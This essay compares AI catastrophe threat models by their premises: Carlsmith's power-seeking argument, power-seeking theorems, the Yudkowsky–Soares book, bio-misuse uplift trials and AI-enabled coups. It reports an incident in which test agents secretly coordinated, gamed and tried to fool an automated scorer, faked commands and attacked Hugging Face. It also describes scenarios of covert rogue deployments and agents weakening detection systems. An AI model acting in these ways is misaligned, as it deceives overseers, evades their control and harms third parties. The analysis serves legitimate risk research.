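# Ranking AI risks by how many contested assumptions they need

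## What does it mean for one AI threat to need fewer assumptions than another?

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe them using threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a particular harm would come about. A threat model's assumptions, or premises, are the claims that must be true for the steps to end in that harm. Some threat models seem to need fewer assumptions than others, which might be a reason to give the risks they describe attention first.

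Ranking AI risks by counting their premises is tempting for practical reasons. Money and researchers' time are scarce, and the obvious alternative, ranking catastrophes by how probable and how bad they would be, is very hard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found few methods for giving catastrophe scenarios probabilities or for comparing one scenario with another. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes because none has happened. Counting premises appears to require no such data.

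People have also long valued economy in theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Einstein's view that science aims to derive as many facts as possible "from the smallest possible number of hypotheses or axioms". But Elliott Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, points out that the preference for simplicity covers several principles, and that the central question is when and why simplicity bears on whether a theory is true. "Fewer assumptions" similarly has at least three meanings, which do not always favour the same threat.

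### A necklace and its premises

Threat modelling is a term from computer security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explains it in *Your Security Plan* (2023) with the example of a homeowner who asks what is worth protecting and from whom, how likely a break-in is, how bad the loss would be, and how much trouble the protection is worth.

Suppose the house contains a valuable necklace. One threat model has three premises: a burglar tries the house this year (A), the burglar gets in (B), and the burglar finds the necklace and takes it (C). If any premise is false, the necklace is safe from this threat.

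To put a number on the threat we need conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the supposition that others are true. P(B|A), read "the probability of B given A", is the chance that the burglar gets in, supposing that one tries. The chain rule then says:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

If there is a 10% chance of an attempted burglary, a 50% chance that an attempt succeeds, and an 80% chance that a successful burglar takes the necklace, the chance that a burglar steals the necklace is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4%.

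The rule is exact however the premises are related, but it is hard to supply the right conditional probabilities. Suppose the lock would stop nine out of ten people who tried it at random. Burglars choose houses that look easy, so a burglar's choice of this house is evidence that its lock is weak, and the right figure for B given A is 50% rather than 10%. Using 10% would give 0.8%, a fifth of the correct answer.

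The 4% is the probability of losing the necklace in this way. The family could also lose it in other ways, so the probability of losing it at all is at least 4%. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith makes a well-known six-premise argument about AI systems that seek power, and he treats his own estimate as a lower bound for the same reason.

Decomposition means splitting a claim into premises so that each can be judged separately. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends it because even experienced assessors struggle to estimate a complex scenario as a whole, whereas each part can become a specific question. Decomposition also helps locate disagreements. Two people who put the probability of the burglary at 4% and 0.8% may find, by comparing premises, that they disagree only about the lock.

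Threat models for AI have the same structure. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. *Threat models*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, cites the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's view that a threat model ideally combines a development model of how people come to build highly capable AI with a risk model of how that AI leads to existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could achieve). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) mostly keeps the term for cases with an adversary who intends harm, like the burglar, but most writers on AI catastrophe also apply it to harms that nobody intends.

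### Chains and alternatives

The burglary argument is conjunctive, meaning that its conclusion follows only if all its premises hold. In a disjunctive argument, any one of several routes is enough to establish the conclusion. For example, the owner could lose the necklace because a burglar steals it or because it slips off at a party.

As the EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* sets out, a conjunction is at most as probable as its least probable part, while a disjunction is at least as probable as its most probable part. For two routes, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), where the subtraction avoids counting the overlap twice. If the burglary has a probability of 4% and the party 3%, the probability that at least one happens is between 4% and 7%, depending on how much they overlap.

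The EA Forum's page calls both forms simplifications, and most real risks mix them. A disaster might occur if two conditions hold together, or if a third holds alone. Safety engineers have drawn such mixtures for decades as fault trees, diagrams that use AND and OR gates to connect small failures to a large one. American regulators used them on a large scale in a 1975 study of nuclear reactors.

Arguments on both sides of the AI debate have the same mixed structure. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development can manage them. He gave three parallel arguments for this conclusion. One of them requires both that AI assistants will screen out manipulative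 messages from other AIs and that new techniques will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used a single nested chain of premises to argue that no one can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system.

The same argument about AI risk can be framed as a conjunction or a disjunction. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from a conjunctive argument for doom and ask how it could fail. They find four main ways: the science proves too hard, humanity bans the research, powerful AI systems turn out to have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable any that lack such goals. Any one of these is enough for survival (a disjunction), so destruction requires all four to fail (a conjunction). We therefore learn little from calling a risk "conjunctive" until we know how probable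 the parts are and how strongly they depend on one another.

### Three meanings of "fewer assumptions"

Saying that one AI threat needs fewer assumptions than another may mean that it depends on fewer premises. It could also mean that its premises are logically weaker, so that the other threat's premises imply them but not the reverse. Or it could mean that informed people dispute fewer of its premises.

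The necklace is enough to pull these apart. Compare two accounts of how it might disappear.

- *Window*: A stranger will climb through the bathroom window and steal the necklace from the bedroom.
- *Anyone*: (a) Someone other than the owner will be in the house. (b) That person will come across the necklace. (c) That person will steal it.

*Anyone* is logically weaker than *Window*, even though it has three premises and *Window* has one. If *Window* is true, *Anyone* must be true too, but *Anyone* could be true without *Window* because it also covers thieving guests and a burglar with a key.

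The family now takes in a lodger. They all accept the insurer's figure of 0.5% for theft through the window, but they disagree about the lodger, so the father puts the chance of *Anyone* at 1% and his daughter puts it at 40%. They all think *Anyone* is more probable than *Window*. *Window* is shorter and far less disputed, while *Anyone* is logically weaker. Length also depends on wording. We could reword *Anyone* as a single premise, "Someone will steal the necklace", and the family would still disagree about the lodger just as much.

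Of the three, length is the easiest to manipulate. Bales remarks that one could divide the harm from AI-generated disinformation into the harm from disinformation distributed on Monday, on Tuesday, and so on, though this would be neither natural nor useful. Carlsmith restated his six premises as three and estimated the risk at about 5% with both versions, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The match is weak evidence that length makes no difference, because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent. He also warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go a certain way. The argument that Cappelen and colleagues examine has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It would be odd to conclude that this argument needs only a third as much to be true as Carlsmith's six-premise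 version.

We can also count the premises of reassuring arguments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one with four premises: human frailty is necessary for AI to pose an existential risk; if so, we can reduce the risk by reducing the frailty; we have reason to do that anyway; and if all this is right, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. The paper describes the last premise as open to debate. Counting premises favors the two-premise case for doom over this argument, but the count doesn't show which of them is sound.

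Many arguments also rest on premises that nobody states. Koçak and colleagues found that the arguments in their collection typically had between four and seven premises, with a median of five, and that 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one that the speaker had left implicit. Yampolskiy's argument, for instance, needs the premise that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely, but he never stated it. Pessimists used slightly more premises than optimists, averaging 5.85 against 5.47. I wouldn't read much into so small a gap among one podcast's guests. The counts also depend on how the extractor divides one premise from the next.

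Logical weakness is the only one of the three that guarantees anything about probability. Whenever a stronger set of premises is true, the weaker set it implies is also true, so the weaker set cannot be less probable. People often judge otherwise when the stronger story is vivid, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. But the guarantee applies only when one set implies the other, which is seldom the case for rival threat models.

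*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* asks "what is the least we need to believe" to justify attention to AI. The essay takes no position on whether AI systems will be agents with goals, whether progress will be fast or slow, or whether there will be one powerful system or many. In these respects, its premises are weaker than Carlsmith's. But it also relies on a premise that Carlsmith does not use, which is that quick gains in human power have tended to raise existential risk. Neither set of premises implies the other, so we cannot tell by logic alone which is more probable. The essay can use weaker premises partly because its conclusion is weaker. It argues that AI is a cause for concern, whereas Carlsmith estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070.

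### Contested is not the same as improbable

A premise is contested when informed people assign it widely different probabilities. A claim can be uncertain or improbable without being contested. The claim that a fair coin will land heads is as uncertain as a claim can be, but everyone agrees that its probability is 50%. Everyone also agrees that a particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win. If half the experts give a claim a 5% probability and the other half give it 95%, the average is 50%, as with the coin, but at least one group is badly wrong about something, and finding out what could change many decisions.

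A threat model with no contested premises may therefore describe a risk that everyone rightly ignores, while one with a fiercely contested premise may describe a risk that some well-informed people think nearly certain. Some premises are also disputed more than others. In the arguments about existential risk that Koçak and colleagues studied, forecasts made up about 11% of the premises but 26% of the root disagreements (those that do not derive from another disagreement), so ten facts about present-day AI could easily be less contentious than a single forecast.

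### Premises assessed and premises assumed

How a threat model treats its claims also complicates every count of assumptions. Bales observes that someone building a threat model about the future can either assess how plausible a claim is or take it as given and work out what follows. He calls the second kind of threat model conditional.

Bales's own argument is conditional. It concerns a "polycrisis", in which several harms from AI aggravate one another until they amount to a catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor will come to dominate the world, that change will be slow enough for humans to keep up with, and that no AI agents will have boundless, insatiable goals. Given those assumptions, he argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, that their interaction will make things much worse than the harms would be separately, and that the total will be catastrophic. The argument has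 three premises if we count only those claims, six if we add the three assumptions, and eight if we include his further assumptions that AI will rapidly grow more sophisticated and will spread through the economy and the military.

*Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe, describes another conditional model, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She asks what would happen if AI companies race to train powerful models, a training method based on human feedback across many kinds of task keeps working at much higher levels of capability, and the companies take only the most basic precautions against an AI takeover. Carlsmith's model is unconditional because he gives every premise a probability and ends with a probability for the catastrophe itself.

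A conditional model tends to look both simpler and more alarming than an unconditional one when the two are compared without adjustment, because it takes its assumptions as given. The chain rule corrects for this. If S is everything the model assumes, the probability of harm by that route is P(S) × P(harm|S). Suppose a conditional model gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, and its assumptions have a 10% chance of all being true. The route then contributes 5%, which is less than the 8% from an unconditional model that had seemed much milder before the adjustment.

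This does not make conditional models inferior. Bales compares his aim to that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without having to show that it will. A government can likewise plan for a race between AI companies before people agree on how likely one is. A ranking, though, needs P(S), which often nobody has estimated. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* supposes that humanity develops superhuman AI and concludes that the future would then, by default, likely be bad on the scale of extinction. AI Impacts adds that it is unclear how likely the argument's premises are. Until someone estimates those probabilities and the probability of superhuman AI, the argument has no definite place in the ranking.

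## What must be true for misaligned AI to take power from humans?

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems whose faulty objectives lead them to seek power their designers never meant them to have. Such a system is misaligned rather than broken, more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a poor presentation.

The argument covers only APS systems, which have three properties. Advanced capability means the system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. Agentic planning means it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means this model is good enough to predict how gaining or losing power would affect its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans ahead but lacks strategic awareness because it models only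 the Go board.

The six premises, with the probabilities he gave them in 2021, say that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in this way and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion in total (65%).
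5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each percentage supposes that the premises above it are true, so the chain rule applies directly:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith asks readers not to rely heavily on his 5% estimate. When he put low-end and high-end figures into the same formula, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also notes that he discusses the subject mostly with people who already worry about it. In a May 2022 note, he raised the total to more than 10% without saying which premises' probabilities had changed.

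The product is a lower bound because it doesn't count similar catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises is false. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The total also leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

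### The case for and against each premise

The first premise rests on forecasts, and the main reason to doubt it in 2021 was that the forecasts were unreliable. In a 2017 survey, experts gave a median chance of at least 30% that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2066, but 10% or less that all labour would be automated by then. Carlsmith put little weight on the exact numbers, though he thought a probability below 10% for APS systems by 2070 would be oddly confident.

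The main argument for the second premise is that planning is useful. Running a business or a research programme means choosing actions for their likely results, and a system that can't do this can't do much of the work that people would pay for. Planning might also appear as a by-product of training a system to be very good at something else. But people have often guessed wrong about which abilities a task requires, and collections of specialised systems might do the work without forming a system that plans.

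The third premise depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any objective. Suppose an AI that runs an electrical grid has faulty objectives that make it leave one town without power in certain storms. This is harmful, but it doesn't threaten humanity. The system becomes much more dangerous if it hacks into extra computers to improve its planning, or resists engineers who try to switch it off. Carlsmith expects capable planners with faulty objectives to do such things by default, for this reason. As a rudimentary example, he cites AI players that OpenAI trained at hide-and-seek. They learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps in their arena, although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding.

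However, developers will train hard to remove any power-seeking they can see, and that may remove much of it. It is probably very difficult to build a system that would avoid seeking power in every possible circumstance, but the premise concerns only the circumstances the system actually meets. The premise also requires that dangerous systems look attractive to deploy. A system could achieve this by pretending to be aligned, but only if its objectives give it a reason to get deployed and nobody detects the pretence, which many people will be looking for.

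If the third premise holds, the fourth becomes likely because so many people will be able to deploy these systems. The least careful will deploy them first, and the rest will feel pressure to follow. But the fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Companies have strong reasons to avoid a mistake of that size, and smaller failures should make them more careful before then.

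The main reason to doubt the fifth premise is that people may learn from failures. The United States cut back on nuclear power after high-profile accidents, and countries have largely refrained from cloning humans. A frightening enough AI failure might lead to recalls, new laws or an international ban. But Carlsmith thinks correction could fail because AI capabilities rise too fast for anyone to learn from accidents, or because safe systems cost more and do less than risky ones, so that careful developers fall behind.

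His sixth premise is the least disputed. It would be false if the AI systems that took over created a future as good as the one humanity had lost, for instance because all sufficiently intelligent agents come to share the right values. He doubts that they would, since a program built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.

### Do theorems show that AI will seek power?

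Several researchers have tried to prove versions of instrumental convergence mathematically. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that their results give little support to the third and fourth premises.

The best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, works by counting. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut itself down, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and enter a room where it can settle in either of two states. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three states, and in four of them the highest reward is in the room. If the room had 99 states, the highest reward would be there in 99% of the assignments. Staying on keeps more options open, so it is the better choice for most of the goals an agent could have.

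Thorstad objects that the argument needs a much stronger claim than this, namely that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He uses the term "premise shifting" for this gap between the claim the theorem supports and the one the argument uses.

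The counting also treats every distribution of rewards alike, as if designers chose one at random. Someone who meets an old lady in the street could help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of those four acts would make helping the wrong choice, but that gives us no reason to expect a halfway decent person to harm her. The theorem describes agents with no moral understanding or motivation, and designers may not build such agents. An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares has the same weakness. In it, an agent takes resources from any region of the universe when it can gain more by using them elsewhere. But somebody has to set how much the agent values each region, and if the designers give a high value to the region where humans live, the agent moves resources towards humans.

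Thorstad also objects that these models make the agent a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand the reasons against it. He doubts, too, that the threats would last once engineers tried to remove them. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The theorem's logic then implies that most goals favour entering Dreamland. If real agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If real agents would see that Dreamland amounts to shutdown, then counting states doesn't predict how they will treat shutdown either.

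I think these objections succeed against the theorems, but they are much weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't rely on a theorem. Thorstad suggests that less formal arguments, including Carlsmith's, might supply the missing support. Carlsmith's argument still depends on an empirical claim about how capable planners behave when something is wrong with their objectives, and there is now some evidence about that.

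### What 2025 and 2026 have changed

The first premise looks much safer to assume than it did in 2021. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the independent evaluator METR, tracks the length of task that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reached about two hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the 2026 figures, estimated that task length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

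These are mostly well-specified tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. But an APS system needs to excel at only some of the tasks that bring power, and hacking is one of them. With more than forty years left until 2070, 65% now looks too low.

Much the same is true of the second premise. Companies have put great effort into general agents that plan, rather than relying on collections of narrow tools, and they use these agents in their own work. Setting both premises to 100% and keeping the other 2021 figures gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. Raising these two premises therefore can't quite double the original estimate. Progress in capability might also raise the third premise, since Carlsmith drew some comfort from the fifty years that researchers would have to learn how to control what AI systems aim at. If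 APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have lost most of that time.

The third and fourth premises are harder to judge, and the most important evidence comes from July 2026. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

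Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They also inferred, wrongly, that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining it illegitimately. They began large joint projects to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find them stealing answers, but most were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

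This looks much like instrumental convergence, since the agents had a test to pass and access to other people's computers was useful for passing it. Carlsmith lists both hacking and illicit coordination with other AI systems as things power-seeking might involve. However, some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gain information for the others, which fits less well because self-preservation is usually the first example of a convergent goal. Carlsmith allows in a footnote, though, that an agent may have reason to help others with similar objectives.

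The incident is weaker evidence for the third premise than it first appears, because the premise is a comparison and the incident doesn't show how much harder it would have been to build a well-behaved model of the same ability. It shows only that a leading developer had built a model capable enough to run on a large scale and prone to this behaviour. The conditions were also unusual. Commenters on LessWrong's page about the investigation pointed out that ExploitGym instructs agents to hack and that some 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, both of which make cheating more likely. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and didn't take part.

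In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, but all the fakes the investigators saw were small tests and easy to notice. However, the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and could not query the model responsible for most of the activity. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

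Two people who treat the first two premises as settled could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from these facts about the third. One might raise it from 40% to 60%, which gives a total of about 15%. The other might blame a badly designed test and a fixable fault and lower it to 20%, which returns the total to 5%.

The fourth premise has not come true on the scale it specifies. Nothing suggests that the July attack cost anywhere near a trillion dollars, and the agents carried it out during an internal test. A few months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. They could not make such deployments highly robust against security and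 monitoring, but METR expected this to change substantially within months.

One reason to doubt the fourth premise was that warning shots would make people more careful. The Hugging Face incident did lead to some correction, but it came late. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the main model, and closed it to its own researchers. Platformer reports that the findings also fed a debate about whether lawmakers should move faster on ways to pace frontier AI development.

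The fifth premise is still mostly untested, but Cotra thinks it is closer to coming true. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. Compared with that, she writes, July felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, covert rogue deployment inside an AI company within another six months. She finds it plausible that they could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. In this scenario, the company would hand over more and more of its work until the agents controlled it, and by then governments and armies might also depend on its systems.

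She gives a date for only the first of these steps and no probability for the whole sequence. Each later step requires the people in charge to miss what is happening or fail to stop it. Being halfway along a scale of misbehaviour also doesn't imply a 50% chance of reaching the end. But the investigation gives some reason to worry that people wouldn't notice. It used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing, and in one case, according to the full report as quoted on LessWrong, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been plainly malicious and deceptive. If humans can investigate AI systems only with the help of similar systems, correction is less dependable than the nuclear comparison suggests.

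No incident could test the sixth premise, because it is largely a judgement about what would make the future valuable.

### The premises of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reach a far more alarming conclusion with a shorter argument. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central idea is that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

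The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional on someone building the AI, so it doesn't need the first two of Carlsmith's premises. Yudkowsky and Soares do believe that the leading companies are trying to build such an AI now, as The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains, but the claim could hold even if the companies never succeeded. However, the book assumes a more capable system than Carlsmith's first premise does. An APS system has to beat the best humans only at some important tasks, whereas the "it" of the title is smarter than humans at everything.

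The book strengthens Carlsmith's third premise, from alignment being "much harder" to its being close to "impossible with current methods". It argues that developers train modern AI rather than designing its goals piece by piece, so the goals it ends up with differ from the ones they trained for. Prometheus Root's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the resulting prediction that AIs "will not hate us" but will have "weird, strange, alien preferences". The argument applies to every developer, however careful, while Carlsmith's fourth premise depends heavily on the careless ones.

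In Carlsmith's version, humanity has one chance to escape after misaligned systems exist but before they cause trillion-dollar damage, and another after that damage but before humans lose control. If the system is superintelligent from the start, it would have no reason to reveal itself before it could win, so humanity may not get these separate chances, and the fourth and fifth premises would merge.

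The sixth premise changes most. Extinction is an existential catastrophe by definition, so that step needs no argument. But the book's argument, though shorter, assumes more in this respect, because it has to show that the AI would kill people as well as take power from them. If humans lived on permanently under AI rule, that would be consistent with Carlsmith's conclusion but not with the book's.

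If the first two premises are granted, Carlsmith's 2021 figures give about 10%. To reach 95%, the third, fourth and fifth premises would have to average more than 98%, even if the sixth were certain. The two estimates assume different conditions, and it is reasonable to fear a superintelligence more than an APS system, but most of the difference between 10% and 95% has to come from the argument that alignment will fail and that nobody will be able to correct it.

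Critics have targeted this part of the argument. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that the book never fully explains some of its premises. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. The second criticism has some merit. If "superintelligence" means a system that can defeat any human attempt to control it, then the fifth premise is true by definition once such a system wants power, and the dispute becomes whether anyone will build one.

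The July attack supports the book's claim that developers don't get quite what they train for, but it can't settle whether the book's prediction is right. The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score, which is much closer to what training rewards than to an alien preference. OpenAI was also able to switch the main model off afterwards, while the prediction is about systems that developers could no longer switch off.

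## What must be true for misuse, power grabs and gradual disempowerment?

Carlsmith's argument fails if AI systems never seek power against their developers' wishes, but other threat models don't need that premise. Someone could use an obedient AI to help make a biological weapon or overthrow a government. The economy and the state might stop serving people once AI did most of the work. Or many smaller harms from AI might leave society too fragile to survive a shock. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, sorts very bad AI outcomes into families that include catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power, and notes that these can overlap.

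The threat models are easier to compare if we write their premises in the same order: what AI must be able to do, who or what makes that ability harmful, why nobody stops it, and how bad the result is. As in Carlsmith's list, each premise is conditional on the ones before it.

They also need the same standard for a bad result. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's people but allows eventual recovery, which an existential risk does not. The Windows on Theory post sets a lower bar, counting as catastrophic any misuse that would radically worsen the course of events for the United States alone. A threat can look more probable than others just because its author set a lower bar. In each list below, the last premise is therefore the one that turns serious harm into an existential catastrophe.

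### Misuse for a biological or cyber attack

1. AI gives attackers substantial uplift, meaning that they can do much more with it than they could with the internet alone.
2. Some of the people it could help want to cause mass harm.
3. Safeguards fail to keep that help from them.
4. They overcome the practical obstacles that AI leaves in place.
5. Defences fail to contain the attack.
6. The harm is catastrophic in scale.
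7. Humanity never recovers.

Researchers have tested the uplift premise directly, but their results seem to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, while others had only the internet. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had attempted without LLMs, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

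In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work on laboratory tasks with or without LLMs for eight weeks. Together, the tasks model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

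So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. The trial did show signs of a modest benefit. People with LLMs did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

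The two studies are consistent if LLMs supply knowledge much more readily than laboratory skill. In that case, the first premise is fairly secure for knowledge, and the threat depends more on the fourth. But the laboratory trial already includes some of the practical obstacles in the fourth premise, so anyone who lowers its figure of 1.4 to account for poor laboratory skill is counting the same difficulty twice. The trial leaves out other obstacles, since the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and no reason to hide their work.

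Both studies also used models from around the middle of 2025, and AI has improved a lot since. Uplift could grow even without better models. Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs working alone often beat novices using them, so the novices were not yet getting all the help the models could give.

How much risk a given uplift adds depends on how likely an attack was without AI. Suppose there was a 0.1% chance per decade that a small group would cause a catastrophic epidemic. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to 0.14%. If AI also leads twice as many people to try, it rises to 0.28%. So the first premise can be true even if AI adds little risk, and a modest uplift can add a lot if the original risk was high.

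Developers have acted on weaker evidence than these trials provide. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons in its own tests, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants. In another test, of practical virology problems, the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities. These results are good reasons for precautions, but none of them measures the probability of an attack.

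The third premise seems easier to meet than developers would like. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. The laboratory trial doesn't test this premise because its models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so it measured what happens if the safeguards have already failed.

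Neither study tested whether anyone wants to carry out an attack. The usual worry is that few people have both the skill and the wish to kill on a large scale, and that AI could give the skill to those who have only the wish. But in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk on research he did at OpenAI, Richard Ngo argues that military programmes have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. A state with expert virologists needs little of the uplift that these trials measured. It can also use its own AI, so refusals by public models would not stop it. Ngo adds that if states are the main danger, releasing models openly might even be desirable, since defenders could use them too. Most people draw the opposite conclusion when they think about terrorists.

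The list also changes for cyberattacks. Making a pathogen requires physical work, whereas an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no human attacker instructing them, so the fourth premise is much easier to meet here. However, defenders can use AI to find and fix the same weaknesses, and they can often restore a damaged system from a backup. Grey and Segerie class attacks that could cripple a country's financial system or essential infrastructure as catastrophic rather than existential.

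The seventh premise is hard to satisfy for either kind of attack. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's population and the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, but societies recovered from both. An engineered pandemic could be worse than any natural one, but Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse from which no civilisation ever rebuilds is possible but extremely unlikely. Someone could therefore reasonably think that a catastrophic attack is fairly likely and an existential one very unlikely.

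### Seizure of power by a small group

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine a different misuse of AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think the people most likely to stage such a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. Their argument needs roughly these premises:

1. AI surpasses the best human experts in skills that are critical for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.
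2. AI can replace the people whose cooperation a ruler now needs.
3. A small group gains control of this AI, and the AI does what the group wants.
4. The group tries to take power.
5. Other people and institutions fail to stop it.
6. The group's rule becomes global or unchallengeable, lasts indefinitely, and destroys most of what humanity could have achieved.

The second premise is the main difference between this and an ordinary coup. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. If enough of them refuse, the regime falls. A ruler with AI systems that could fight and govern would no longer need their cooperation.

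The third premise could come true in any of several ways. A head of state might openly order AI systems that are loyal only to the office-holder. An executive or engineer might secretly build in a loyalty that nobody else can detect. Or a few people at the leading company might have access to abilities that no one else has yet.

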